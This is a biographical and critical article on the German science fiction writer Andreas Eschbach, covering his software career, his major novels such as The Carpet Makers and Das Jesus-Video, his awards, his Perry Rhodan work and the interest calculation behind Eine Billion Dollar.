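# Andreas Eschbach: from aerospace studies and software to science fiction

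## Engineering studies, software work and early writing, to 1996

Andreas Eschbach, born in Ulm in south-western Germany on 15 September 1959, is a German novelist who writes science fiction and thrillers. Many people who don't read science fiction know him for *Das Jesus-Video* (1998), in which archaeologists find the manual for a video camera in a two-thousand-year-old grave, or for *Eine Billion Dollar* (2001; *One Trillion Dollars* in English). *Handzeichen*, in the careers magazine karriereführer, counts him among the most widely read science fiction authors in Germany and praises how those two bestsellers raise questions of technology and philosophy. In SF Encyclopedia's *Eschbach, Andreas*, the critic John Clute credits him with mature control of the stock ideas of hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that tries to keep to known science. Eschbach came to this work from computing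 and was over thirty-five before he made a living from his books.

Accounts of Eschbach's career often mention two awards. Science fiction professionals vote each year on the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, named after a German pioneer of the genre from the late nineteenth century. The Science Fiction Club Deutschland (SFCD) has given the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis annually since 1985 to the best German-language novel and the best short story. Older biographical notes still use the award's earlier name, SFCD-Literaturpreis. *Perry Rhodan*, which Eschbach read as a boy and later wrote for, is a German science fiction series written by a team of authors and published weekly in booklet form since 1961.

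### Stuttgart and the software years

After school Eschbach enrolled in aerospace engineering at the University of Stuttgart, but he left without a degree. Most short biographies obscure this, though they contain nothing false. Kosmos' *Products by Andreas Eschbach*, a publisher's author page, says he studied aerospace engineering and then worked as a software developer, as does the blurb for *Eine Billion Dollar* that Open Library reproduces. The German "studierte" covers anyone who enrolled, but English readers tend to assume that someone who "studied aerospace engineering" earned a degree. Encyclopedia.com's *Eschbach, Andreas 1959–* uses the safer word "attended". Only the magazine karriereführer states that he did not finish. This is unlikely to be a mistake, because the magazine was presenting him to young engineers as a former aerospace student, and none of the other biographies credits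 him with a degree.

The biographical notes don't include the years Eschbach was enrolled or his reason for leaving his studies. Attributing his departure to an interest in computers or writing would be guesswork.

Eschbach worked as a software developer and systems analyst in the 1980s, according to a 2009 author note in ebook.de's listing for *Perry Rhodan 1935: Der Gesang der Stille*. The note is the fullest of the short summaries of his working life. A systems analyst studies how an organisation handles its information and describes it precisely enough for developers to build from. The summaries list no employer, client or commercial product, so it is unknown what Eschbach programmed or for whom.

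Eschbach's 1992 handbook, *Software nach Maß: Planung, Realisierung und Kontrolle von EDV-Projekten*, gives at least some idea of the kind of work he did. *Eschbach, Andreas 1959–* lists it under the clumsy English title *Software after Measure*. "Nach Maß" means "made to measure", and "EDV" is the older German abbreviation for electronic data processing, so the book's subject is how to plan, carry out and control custom software projects. Author Wars' *Software nach Mass*, a bibliographic record with data from the German National Library, describes a 228-page hardcover with a diskette, priced at 79 marks.

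The handbook is very probably the novelist's, although his publishers' notes omit it and another Andreas Eschbach works in software consulting. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' profile *Andreas Eschbach* describes this second man, a computer science graduate who founded the software company eschbach and has led projects for chemical manufacturers. But the bibliography at encyclopedia.com is unmistakably the novelist's, and the handbook's date and subject suit someone who had worked in software for several years and was about to set up as a consultant.

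In 1993 he and a partner founded an IT consultancy (EDV-Beratung). Encyclopedia.com does not mention the partner and lists Eschbach as founder and managing director from 1993 to 1996. Kosmos also gives 1996 as the end of his time as managing director. The author note at ebook.de gives no year but says he left after the success of his first published novel, which had appeared in 1995, so the accounts agree. The note's German wording also implies that he withdrew from the firm, not that the firm closed. The firm's name and customers are obscure, as are those of his earlier employers.

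The record does include one program Eschbach wrote for himself, a word processor on which he composed his novels for a long time, according to the *Gesang der Stille* listing. The listing presents this as a sign that the world of the future had long been his hobby, in his profession as well as in his books. It seems just as plausible that he wanted such a tool and knew how to build it. The listing doesn't specify which novels he wrote with it or what it could do that commercial programs could not.

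Eschbach may later have worked on another writing program. *How will you write?*, a comparison of writing software by the self-publishing company tredition, credits him with designing some functions in Papyrus, a commercial program for authors. The credit is a passing remark within a recommendation, with no details of which functions he designed or when. It is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with his having already written a word processor and used it for his own books.

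### Twenty years of writing before the first novel

Eschbach started writing at twelve, before his engineering studies, and produced novels, short stories and radio plays. At thirteen he was also avidly reading *Perry Rhodan* booklets. His first story was published in 1975, when he was fifteen and still at school. In a January 2010 conversation with the Hungarian science fiction magazine *Galaktika*, published by ekultura.hu as *Interview with Andreas Eschbach* (2011), he called the story no good at all, as one would expect from a pupil of that age.

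The interviewer asked why readers had then had to wait twenty years for a novel. Eschbach answered that in between he had written at least ten that he did not mean to publish, most of which he never finished. He still has the manuscripts but will not publish them because he thinks they are not good. Some of this early work was evidently for young readers. He said that when a publisher asked him for young adult novels after 2000, it was almost like coming home, because he had started out writing such books when he was that age himself.

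*Die Haarteppichknüpfer* (1995; *The Carpet Makers* in English), generally counted as his first novel, was thus roughly his eleventh attempt. He said he had needed the time to learn the craft and to gain some life experience, which he thought just as important for a writer. He did not mention computers in that answer, though he worked in software for much of that time.

Some of his short fiction appeared in the meantime, mostly in literary magazines. In December 1985 *Flugasche* printed "Die Haarteppichknüpfer", a story about people who spend their whole lives knotting a single carpet from human hair. Ten years later it became the first chapter of the novel of the same name, and Eschbach told ekultura.hu that he had changed only its title. English-language bibliographies have confused the titles a little. The interviewer, working from an online database, asked him about a 1985 story called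 "The Carpetmaker's Son", which is the title of Doryl Jensen's translation, published in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in January 2001.

"Dolls" followed in 1991 in the German computer magazine *c't*, while he was working in computing. It is usually described as his first professional publication.

Accounts of his career therefore start at different dates. Eschbach and his interviewer started with his first printed story, in 1975, while others start with his first professional one, in 1991. "Professional" here means roughly that the story appeared in a commercial periodical rather than a school, amateur or small literary magazine. Both dates are correct as long as the writer says which kind of publication is meant. Clute's entry in SF Encyclopedia doesn't. It says Eschbach began publishing "work of genre interest" with "Dolls", and the same sentence discusses *Die Haarteppichknüpfer*,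 whose opening chapter had been in print since 1985. By Clute's own standard that chapter came before "Dolls", so his date is correct only for professional publication.

### Two occupations at once, 1992 to 1996

Eschbach was writing long before he enrolled at Stuttgart, and his software career and fiction both gained momentum in the early 1990s. Short biographies tend to present his studies, programming and writing as successive stages, which does not fit the dates. In 1992 the handbook on software projects appeared and he began work on *Die Haarteppichknüpfer*. He founded the consultancy in 1993, with the novel under way, so he did not yet seem to be leaving computing.

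In the summer of 1994, Eschbach received a grant for highly gifted new writers from the Arno Schmidt Foundation, named after the experimental German novelist. He was thirty-four and had been writing for more than twenty years. He had begun his first novel in 1992 and, as he told ekultura.hu, needed about a year and a half for it. If he worked on it without a break, he finished between the middle of 1993 and the middle of 1994, before the grant or just as it arrived. This makes it hard to accept, as it stands, the Open Library blurb's claim that he wrote the novel while holding the grant.

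This calculation is approximate. Eschbach described the work as very uneven, with some chapters taking a day and others months, and the year and a half may be working time spread over a longer period. In that case the grant could have supported him through the last chapters or the revision, but it cannot have supported him through the whole book. Where the blurb and his own account disagree, his account is more reliable because it comes from him directly and agrees with the starting date in the note at ebook.de.

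The Munich publisher Schneekluth brought the novel out in hardcover in the spring of 1995, and the SFCD gave it its prize for best novel in 1996. Eschbach then withdrew from the consultancy and has been a full-time writer since the middle of that year. *Eschbach, Andreas 1959–* says the reception of his writing eventually encouraged him to give up information technology. The *Gesang der Stille* listing says the reviews, the readers and the prize together gave him an ideal basis for making writing his profession. Neither account gives sales figures or quotes Eschbach on money.

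Giving up the firm looks bolder given that Eschbach had no bestseller yet. He had published one prize-winning novel, and a second, *Solarstation*, came out that same year. karriereführer dates his breakthrough to *Das Jesus-Video* and *Eine Billion Dollar*, and the first of these was still two years away.

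## The first novels and the success of "Das Jesus-Video"

The success of *Die Haarteppichknüpfer* led Eschbach to leave his consultancy. In the novel's opening lines, which Penguin prints in English as an extract from *The Hair-Carpet Weavers*, a man squats at the frame where his father and grandfather sat and ties knots in fine hair under an old magnifying lens. On a good day the carpet grows by a patch the size of his fingernail, and a single carpet takes him his whole life.

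### A novel made of separate stories

*The Carpet Makers*, a starred review in Kirkus Reviews (2005), describes a planet whose whole economy rests on carpets knotted from human hair. A carpet maker marries several women for the colour and beauty of their hair. He sells his one finished carpet, and the money supports his son while the son knots the next. Only one son can inherit, so the father has to kill any others. Traders bring the carpets to the spaceport, and imperial ships take them away. Everyone on the planet believes they go to the Emperor's palace. Meanwhile, rebels on the empire's central world are searching the imperial archives. They find no hair carpets in the palace, but they learn that more than ten thousand planets make them and that every carpet goes to a place that no imperial star chart shows.

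Readers therefore learn how people live with the custom long before they learn its purpose, which is small and personal. Publishers Weekly's review *The Carpet Makers* (2005) partly reveals it by describing whole cultures "trapped in stagnation by one powerful man's petty anger".

Eschbach told ekultura.hu how he arrived at this design. He wanted to write about people who devote their lives to something so extreme that one could doubt it was worth a life, which led him to the image of the hair carpets. He started with only a short story, which became the first chapter, and the idea for a companion piece that would show the absurdity of it all from the other side. The companion piece became the second-to-last chapter, which gives the explanation. The two stories were too far apart for a reader to get from one to the other, so he decided to write more in between. Each would be complete in itself,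 but read in order they would tell a different and much bigger story.

Keeping to this plan took part of the year and a half he spent on the book. He tested whether each chapter would be meaningful to someone who knew nothing of the rest, then refined it. He did not say who the test readers were, and his wording does not rule out that he was sometimes one himself.

In *Andreas Eschbach, The Carpet Makers*, Jörn Grote compares the book to a fix-up, the science fiction term for a novel assembled from short stories. The comparison suits how the book reads better than how Eschbach wrote it. A fix-up usually joins existing stories, but Eschbach started with one published story and wrote most of the others to lead to an ending he already knew. Grote was struck that most of the episodes stay on a very small scale, yet each adds to the larger picture. This economy helps explain how Eschbach fits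 the fall of a galactic empire into about three hundred pages.

The structure also divided critics when the English edition appeared. Publishers Weekly granted that the vignettes form "a fragile whole" but found that they lacked urgency and focus, that the revelation came almost as an afterthought, and that the book had no real characters or sustained plot. Roland Green of *Booklist*, whose review appears on Macmillan's page *The Carpet Makers*, saw many well-drawn characters and a fluidly integrated story despite the short episodes. In *It Was a Dark and Stormy Galaxy*, Gerald Jonas (2005) of the *New York Times Book Review* called the plot intricate and ultimately satisfying, and admired how Eschbach starts with one tightly focused scene and widens the view in calculated steps.

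The publisher's selection of reviews is not a fair sample. Macmillan also quotes Publishers Weekly, but it omits the complaint about structure and stops halfway through the sentence about the missing characters, which makes a mixed review read like praise. The reservation deserves some weight because it follows from the method. If every chapter has to make sense to a newcomer, few characters can carry over from one to the next, and readers who want to follow one person through a novel will miss that here.

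Other readers have valued the book for its picture of work and power. John Clute, in SF Encyclopedia, reads it as an inverted space opera in which the usual open galaxy becomes a prison. Jessica Hemmings, in *Crafting Extremes in Andreas Eschbach's The Hair-Carpet Weavers*, treats it as a portrait of textile work done by men, which histories of embroidery as women's work had overlooked. Eschbach attributed the novel's success to its unusual form and perhaps to its story. He told ekultura.hu that he would not dare predict whether any given reader would like it, only that none would forget it.

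*Quest* (2001) takes place in the universe of *Die Haarteppichknüpfer*, 80,000 years earlier. According to Jonas, the fallen empire lasted 250,000 years, which would put *Quest* well inside its reign. Eschbach agreed with an interviewer that the book was more of a prequel than a sequel, and called the ties between the two novels rather thin. Each helps readers understand the other, but many people have read *Quest* on its own, and by his account it did even better than the earlier book. The title is the surname of the hero, the spaceship commander Eftalan Quest, who leads a hugely ambitious expedition, and Eschbach also meant the English word. In 2010 he was planning more novels in this universe, all of them formally unorthodox.

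### A camera manual in an ancient grave

*Das Jesus-Video* has a simpler premise. Stephen Foxx, a young American on an archaeological dig in Israel, finds the skeleton of a man who died about two thousand years ago, along with the instruction manual for a Sony video camera that will not go on sale for another three years. Foxx and others conclude that the man came from the near future and almost certainly used the camera to film Jesus. If so, the camera may still be where he hid it.

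The fullest study of the book, Nicole Pölz's University of Vienna thesis *Andreas Eschbachs Roman Das Jesus Video im Vergleich mit der gleichnamigen filmischen Realisation* (2013), compares it with the television film. Pölz points out that Eschbach never explains how the time travel worked. Readers learn from a letter the traveller left behind only that he had not planned the journey and could not return. The characters argue about whether such a trip is possible and what it might change, and a novelist named Peter Eisenhardt pursues these questions in a subplot.

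The main plot is a race among three parties to find the recording. Foxx searches for himself, with the help of a fellow student, Judith Menez. The media magnate John Kaun, who is paying for the dig, wants the recording for the recognition it would bring him. Vatican agents want to keep it from the public because it might contradict church doctrine. Most chapters open with an invented document, such as an excavation report, an encyclopedia entry or an email, which makes the chase seem factual.

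This hunt fills 38 of the 43 chapters and appears to fail when a priest from Rome destroys the camera. In the next three chapters, set three years later, the professor in charge of the dig admits that he has had the tapes since 1947 and has been waiting for someone to invent a machine that could play them. Two years after that, a young man on his way to Israel shows Foxx his new Sony camera, which completes the time loop. Eschbach builds the suspense on an ordinary technical fact, that a recording is useless without the right player, and does not explain the physics of time travel.

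### Paperback, film and sequel

*Das Jesus-Video* is a thriller set in present-day Israel with a single impossible event, so it is easy to follow for people who don't usually read science fiction. That probably helped the book, but it doesn't fully explain its success, because the same text did poorly at first. Schneekluth published it in 1998 as *Jesus Video*, a 606-page hardcover that cost 44 marks according to Author Wars. It became a bestseller only when Bastei Lübbe added "Das" to the title and brought it out in 2000 as a paperback for 16.90 marks. Author Wars records a fifth printing by June of that year and an eighth by November. By 2002 the paperback had reached its thirteenth. The novel had won prizes in the meantime, but the lower price and a mass-market publisher seem to have made the difference.

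There is no reliable sales figure for the novel, and the number of printings is of little use without their sizes. *One Trillion Dollars* (roxykade, 2014), a blog repost of a 2014 publisher's announcement, gives the closest available figure, a German print run of 2.9 million copies for all of Eschbach's books combined. This figure counts copies printed, not sold, and does not separate this novel from the others.

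The television channel ProSieben first broadcast the two-part film *Das Jesus Video*, 182 minutes long, on 5 December 2002, according to filmportal.de. Bastei Lübbe issued a new paperback with photographs from the film that same month. Pölz reports eight versions of the script and a budget of about five million dollars, high for a German production. The director, Sebastian Niemann, shot for 58 days, mainly in Morocco, because of the political tension in Israel and because he could not get permission to film at places such as the Western Wall. Pölz also mentions ratings close to a record but gives no number, and her account of Eschbach's career follows his own website.

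Niemann and his co-writer Martin Ritzenhoff changed a great deal, and Ritzenhoff said they had used only motifs from the novel. The wealthy American Foxx became a German student, Steffen Vogt, who turns out to be the time traveller. In the novel, the video shows a living man at a meal who talks with a sick child and seems to heal the child, and copies spread around the world. In the film, the video shows only a body in a tomb, and a helicopter explosion destroys the recording before the public can see it.

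Pölz preferred the film. The idea of the novel fascinated her, but she found the book too long, with confusing subplots and minor characters who add little to the story, and she thought its criticism of the church was close to cliché. ITTDB's *Das Jesus Video*, an entry in a database of time travel fiction, instead criticises the film as a melodramatic three-hour chase that distracts from the more interesting religious questions. The film's cuts help explain both views, since they removed much of the material that slowed the novel down, including some of the discussion that the ITTDB reviewer found lacking.

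Outside science fiction, the novel has also been grouped with books about Jesus. *… in diesem Namen aber …*, a survey from the University of Augsburg's online library, lists it with other German-language Jesus novels published since the early 1990s. The survey describes these novels as varying widely in literary quality but does not rate Eschbach's book in the list.

Sixteen years after the original, Eschbach returned to the story in *Der Jesus-Deal* (2014), a 733-page hardcover. Foxx has always believed that Vatican agents stole the original video, but according to the blurb in Margins' *Der Jesus-Deal*, he learns almost too late that another group took it as part of an old plan to bring about the end of the world as we know it. The journey through time in the first book was accidental, but in this one, according to Sack's *The Jesus-Deal Collection*, a bookseller's entry for the English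 audio version, Samuel Barron deliberately sends his son and three companions back to bring Jesus into the present.

### Translations

*Die Haarteppichknüpfer* appeared in France in 1998 as *Des milliards de tapis de cheveux*. According to Tor's author page, it was the first translation of Eschbach's work and the first German science fiction novel published in France in eighteen years. It later won prizes in France and Belgium. By the mid-2000s, his books had appeared in nine languages besides English, including Czech, Japanese, Russian and Turkish, according to *Eschbach, Andreas 1959–*.

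*The Carpet Makers* did not appear in English until 2005, when the American publisher Tor released Doryl Jensen's translation. The American novelist Orson Scott Card, who had helped to discover the book, wrote the introduction. Kirkus Reviews called the ten-year delay "damning evidence of how parochial SF publishing can be".

Sources differ on how many more of Eschbach's books have appeared in English. SF Encyclopedia lists one further translation, *Lord of All Things* (2014), Samuel Willcocks's version of *Herr aller Dinge* (2011). For *Eine Billion Dollar*, it gives only a literal rendering of the title. An author note on the e-book service Everand calls *The Carpetmakers* his "only other book translated into English", which may have been true when it was written but no longer is. The German publisher Bastei Lübbe sells an English e-book of 1,042 pages, *One Trillion Dollars*, which the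 Australian bookseller Angus & Robertson dates to 15 August 2014. Bibliographers may have missed it because no British or American publisher was involved.

At least three of his novels are available in English from commercial publishers. The bibliography site Fantastic Fiction lists a fourth title, *The Hair Carpet Weavers* (2020), but that Penguin book is Jensen's translation of *Die Haarteppichknüpfer* under a new name. Neither *Quest* nor *Das Jesus-Video*, Eschbach's best-known story, is on these lists. French readers can buy the latter as *Jésus vidéo*, while in English it exists as a dubbed film, *The Hunt for the Hidden Relic*, and a 216-minute audio drama from Bastei Lübbe.

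### Eschbach on genre

In 2010 an interviewer suggested to Eschbach that he had turned away from science fiction, though nearly all his books still had something fantastic in them. Eschbach would neither confirm nor deny it. He said he did not care at all whether a new novel fitted a genre, because that was the bookseller's concern, and that his job was to make the best book he could out of an idea.

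He did object to the word "fantastic". He said that the core of science fiction is its scientific elements, and that all his novels have these, along with equally important philosophical questions. Under this definition, whether a story is set in a far-off empire or in today's world is more a question of form than of content, and *Die Haarteppichknüpfer* and *Das Jesus-Video* have more in common than their covers suggest. His claim is easier to accept for *Das Jesus-Video*, with its excavation reports and arguments about time travel, than for *Die Haarteppichknüpfer*, which most reviewers discussed in terms of custom, cruelty and power. By making this claim, he also more or less classified all his novels as science fiction, which is slightly at odds with his indifference to labels.

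He more firmly rejected going back to "pure science fiction", a term he said he despised. Most new work in the field seemed to him to repeat worn-out stories, and the novels that had excited him in the previous ten years or so were mostly mainstream. He did not intend to write as people had thirty years earlier. He said others could shelve his books as science fiction or as something else, as long as they shelved them.

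## Prizes, Perry Rhodan and the later career

The people who decide Germany's two main science fiction awards have readily classed Eschbach as a science fiction writer. Between 1996 and 2021 they gave him seventeen prizes, for twelve novels and two short stories. Both awards honour work from the previous year, so the dates below are one year after publication.

### Seventeen prizes

| Year | Work | Award |
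|---|---|---|
| 1996 | *Die Haarteppichknüpfer* | Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis |
| 1997 | *Solarstation* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis |
| 1998 | "Die Wunder des Universums" (story) | Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis |
| 1999 | *Das Jesus-Video* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis |
| 2000 | *Kelwitts Stern* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
| 2002 | *Quest* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
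| 2004 | *Der Letzte seiner Art* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis |
| 2008 | *Ausgebrannt* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
| 2009 | "Survival-Training" (story) | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, shared with Heidrun Jänchen |
| 2010 | *Ein König für Deutschland* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
| 2012 | *Herr aller Dinge* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
| 2019 | *NSA – Nationales Sicherheits-Amt* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
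| 2020 | *Perry Rhodan – Das größte Abenteuer* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |
| 2021 | *Eines Menschen Flügel* | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis |

Eschbach has won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis twelve times, for eleven novels and one story. Published totals differ, mostly because nobody updated them. Margins credits five of his novels with the award, which was correct from 2004 until *Ausgebrannt* won in 2008. Other reference articles give nine novels, which was correct after *NSA* won, or eleven wins in two categories, which matches his total in 2020 if the shared story is counted. The American trade magazine Locus confirms the wins for *NSA* in *2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2019) and for *Eines Menschen Flügel* in *2021 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2021).

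A press release from the Kurd Laßwitz Preis (2026) describes how the voting works. Authors, translators, editors, publishers, artists and specialist journalists who work professionally in Germany, Austria or Switzerland may propose titles. A selection committee helps settle the ballot, and the professionals then have two months to distribute points. Specialist juries decide the translation and radio drama categories. The winners receive no money.

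In 2026 the professionals proposed 41 novels, and ten reached the ballot. Of the 290 people entitled to vote, 116 took part and 91 voted on the novels. Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham* won with 204 points, and the runner-up received 129. Voters can also choose "no prize" if they find no nominee worthy, and in 1998 no novel received the award.

The SFCD leaves the choice of winners for its Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis to a much smaller group. The club's members chose them by poll in the first two years, but a committee of volunteers has decided since then, according to the award's *The German Science Fiction Award (Information in English)*. The volunteers try to read all new German-language science fiction. The winner in each category now receives 1,000 euros and a medal based on an idea by Eschbach. His first three wins came under the award's old name, which the club kept until 1998.

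A Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis shows that the author's colleagues thought highly of a book. The busy professionals who vote can't be expected to know all ten nominees, which probably helps a novelist whose books they read anyway. The SFCD committee's choice is better evidence that a book was compared with the rest of the year's output, though it reflects the taste of a few people. Neither award measures sales or a book's standing with critics outside the genre.

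Eschbach won eleven of the 25 votes that the professionals held on the best novel from 1997 to 2021. Wolfgang Jeschke, the next most successful novelist in the award's history, has four wins in that category. The committee chose three of the same novels early on, but it picked other authors in 2008, 2010, 2012, 2019 and 2020, when the professionals again voted for Eschbach. File 770's *2017 Deutsche Science Fiction Preis Shortlist* includes his *Teufelsgold*, but the committee gave the prize to Dirk van den Boom.

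A dislike of bestsellers would not explain this, since the committee honoured Frank Schätzing's *Der Schwarm* in 2005 and Marc-Uwe Kling's *Qualityland* in 2018. It seems more likely that a familiar name helps more in a poll of colleagues than with a committee that reads everything, but the lists of winners can't prove it, and the committee may simply have liked his later novels less.

### Writing for *Perry Rhodan*

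*Das größte Abenteuer*, which won in 2020, belongs to *Perry Rhodan*, the series Eschbach had read as a boy. The series has been one continuous story since 1961, as the publisher points out in its preface to a sample from Vandemaan and Montillon (2018), *Mythos Erde*. *Mythos Erde* was issue 3000, announced for February 2019.

A new Perry Rhodan booklet comes out every week, which is too fast for a single writer, so several authors work at the same time. One or two members of the team plan the story well ahead and write an outline for each issue, which German fans know as the "Exposé". The editors assign the issue to an author, who turns the outline into a short novel, and they check the result against the rest of the series. Because the authors work in parallel, they depend on outlines for issues that nobody has written yet. A guest author joins for an issue or two, takes over other people's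 characters and conflicts, and has to leave them where the next author expects to find them.

Writing for *Perry Rhodan* was almost the opposite of the freedom Eschbach had had with *Die Haarteppichknüpfer*, but he was delighted to be invited. His first guest novel was issue 1935, *Der Gesang der Stille* (1998, "The Song of Silence"). He called it the fulfilment of a childhood dream and said it was almost as if Paul McCartney had phoned to ask him to make a new record together.

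The comparison casts Eschbach as the fan, but the series also stood to gain. By 1998 he had won both German awards, and a prizewinning novelist could draw some attention from readers who normally ignored the weekly booklet. Issue 1935 fell in the middle of a running story, so it probably served more to feature his name than to mark a turning point in the plot.

The position of the later guest novels suggests what the editors wanted from them. *Perry Rhodan* consists of long story arcs called cycles, which have usually begun at issue numbers divisible by 100. Issue 2295, *Die Rückkehr* (2005, "The Return"), appeared near the end of one cycle, when the writers have to bring many threads together. Issue 2503, *Die Falle von Dhogar* (2009, "The Trap of Dhogar"), came just after the start of another and had to help establish it.

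Eschbach's issue 2700, *Der Techno-Mond* (2013, "The Techno-Moon"), opened a cycle, the most prominent position for a guest author because publishers use such issues to attract new readers and win back former ones. In 2015 he wrote two consecutive issues, 2812 and 2813, *Willkommen im Tamanium!* ("Welcome to the Tamanium!") and *An Rhodans Grab* ("At Rhodan's Grave"). These brought his total to six guest novels in seventeen years, in a series that had passed 2,800 issues.

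His smaller contributions include "Ein unbedeutender Mann" ("An Insignificant Man"), a short story in issue 2614 (2011). It was the 25th instalment of *Stellaris*, a series of short stories printed as an extra in the regular booklets. Author Wars' *Perry Rhodan und ich* also lists an essay he wrote that year to introduce the volume of the official *Perry Rhodan* chronicle covering 1975 to 1980.

Unlike the guest novels, *Perry Rhodan – Das größte Abenteuer* (2019) could be read without knowing the series. The weekly story began with Rhodan, an American astronaut, commanding the spaceship Stardust on a flight to the Moon in 1971, and Eschbach wrote about the years before that flight. According to the blurb at Bookbot, an online bookseller, he tells of Rhodan's youth, his political escapades, his time as a test pilot and a secret history of human spaceflight. Here the Apollo missions have failed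 disastrously, and the Stardust is America's last desperate attempt to win the race to the Moon. The publisher recommended the book to fans of Frank Schätzing and the Chinese novelist Cixin Liu, evidently hoping to reach people who would never buy a booklet.

In J-Novel Club's *Interview with Klaus N. Frick, Editor-in-Chief at Pabel-Moewig Verlag in Germany* (2022), Frick, who edits *Perry Rhodan*, said that many science fiction fans had been nervous about starting the series. He gave this as the reason his company launched *Perry Rhodan NEO*, a separate series that retells the story from the beginning. Eschbach's novel about the hero's early life also gives new readers a place to start, in a single volume, and it let him decide the structure of a whole book again.

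Eschbach probably wrote a seventh guest novel, issue 3297, *Unter dem Himmel von Gatas* (2024, "Under the Sky of Gatas"). Margins credits him with it, but Author Wars' *Perry Rhodan Glossar (Perry Rhodan #3297)* confirms only the title and year, so the attribution rests on one catalogue.

The chapter summary at perryrhodan.us (2024) describes a story that would suit Eschbach. Its narrator, Andri Saletan, is of human descent but lives among the aliens of the planet Gatas and considers himself one of them. When attackers who appear human strike the planet, his neighbours become suspicious of people like him. He keeps his children home from school, looks after his animals and follows the crisis on the news. Later he has to rescue his partner from a wrecked laboratory and his children from a kidnapper. Perry Rhodan appears only at the end, in a broadcast. Eschbach also showed a galactic empire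 through the lives of ordinary people in *Die Haarteppichknüpfer*, but the resemblance does not prove that he wrote this story.

### Young readers, teaching and the recent novels

Alongside the thrillers and the booklets, Eschbach has written about fifteen novels for young readers since 2002. The first, *Perfect Copy*, is about a boy who may be a clone. *Das Marsprojekt* (2004) began a five-novel series, completed in 2008, about young people who have grown up in a settlement on Mars. The trilogy *Black\*Out*, *Hide\*Out* and *Time\*Out* followed between 2010 and 2012. A second trilogy, *Aquamarin*, *Submarin* and *Ultramarin* (2015–2019), is about a girl who discovers she can breathe under water. His most recent books for this audience are *Gliss* (2021) and *ZAP* (2023).

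He has also taught writing. *Gastautor mit Ambitionen*, a profile on the bookseller's site ebook.de, mentions seminars in Wolfenbüttel, Lower Saxony, and at the academy of his publisher Lübbe.

From 2020 to 2024 Eschbach alternated between his two audiences, publishing adult novels in the even years. *Eines Menschen Flügel* (2020, "A Human's Wings") takes place on a planet whose settlers gave their descendants wings because the ground was deadly. *Freiheitsgeld* (2022, "Freedom Money") is set in a Europe where the state pays everyone a basic income. BookWyrm, a site where readers catalogue books, lists Lübbe as the publisher of *Die Abschaffung des Todes* (2024, "The Abolition of Death").

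In 2025 Eschbach again wrote about characters created by others. *Die Auferstehung* ("The Resurrection") brings back the Three Investigators, the boy detectives of an American series that has stayed far more popular in Germany than in the United States. In the novel they are grown men who have gone their separate ways. A young woman who vanished in the Brazilian rainforest many years earlier reappears, and each of the three comes across the case in a different way, according to Schweitzer Online.

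Kosmos' *The Resurrection* announced a paperback of the 2025 novel for July 2026, while Schweitzer Online expected it around January 2027. These dates can mislead anyone looking for Eschbach's latest work, because the paperback is a new edition of an existing book.

Lübbe published his latest novel, *Ins fahle Herz des Sommers*, on 27 April 2026. At 240 pages, it is about a third as long as *Der Jesus-Deal*. Bastei Lübbe's page for foreign publishers, *Into the Pale Heart of Summer*, describes a near future in which heat has made the south uninhabitable and national governments are little more than a façade. People with money have left for places such as Greenland and Siberia. Fausto has stayed behind with a few neighbours in an almost empty village, where he falls in love with Valérie, a quiet stranger whom the heat hardly seems to trouble. The novel reached number 18 on the hardcover bestseller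 list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

*Ins fahle Herz des Sommers* came out too late for the 2026 awards, which went to books from 2025, but it will be eligible for both the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis in 2027. None of the ten novels on the 2026 Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis ballot was by Eschbach, who last won in 2021. Uwe Hermann won in 2022, Aiki Mira from 2023 to 2025 and Westerboer in 2026. The SFCD committee also chose other writers for the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, including Sven Haupt in 2022 (Locus, *2022 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners*, 2022) and Westerboer in 2023 (Locus, *2023 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners*, 2023).

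## How programming and calculation enter the fiction

In the January 2010 interview on ekultura.hu, Eschbach said he didn't really know what inspired his writing, but something had to excite him, perhaps a strange piece of information, a subject or even a calculation. He added that calculations had in the end inspired a lot of his novels. He didn't say which calculations or novels, and he didn't mention computers. The remark is good evidence that arithmetic starts some of his plots, but arithmetic doesn't require programming experience, so it's unclear whether his years as a software developer had anything to do with it.

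### A fortune at four per cent

*Eine Billion Dollar* (2001) is the most likely example, since its plot depends on a single calculation. John Fontanelli, a pizza delivery man in New York, learns that he has inherited a trillion dollars (a German "Billion" is a million millions). His distant ancestor, a Florentine merchant, put a modest amount in the bank in the sixteenth century, and the Vacchis, a family of Italian lawyers, have looked after it since.

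A deposit at 4% grows by a factor of 1.04 each year if nobody withdraws the interest, so after *n* years it has grown by a factor of 1.04ⁿ. Over 500 years this factor is about 330 million, which would turn roughly $3,000 into a trillion. Eschbach's merchant deposits 300 florins, worth about $10,000, for 470 years. The factor is then about 101 million, and the result is just over a trillion dollars. Because his money has 30 fewer years to grow, the merchant has to start with more than three times as much.

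The result looks absurd because most of the growth comes so late. After 235 years, half the term, the deposit is worth about $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the final sum. Money at 4% doubles roughly every eighteen years, so half of Fontanelli's fortune accumulated after he was born. The sum is also very sensitive to the interest rate. At 3% he would inherit about $11 billion, and at 5% about $91 trillion.

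The premise therefore needs a steady average return over nearly five centuries of wars, bank failures and currency collapses. Eschbach anticipated this objection by having the Vacchis spread the money over many banks in several countries early on, and one of them explains that they averaged 4% despite some setbacks. They also regard the work as a sacred duty, which is why none of them ever stole the money. This is a fair answer for a novel, though the reader has to believe in a very unusual family.

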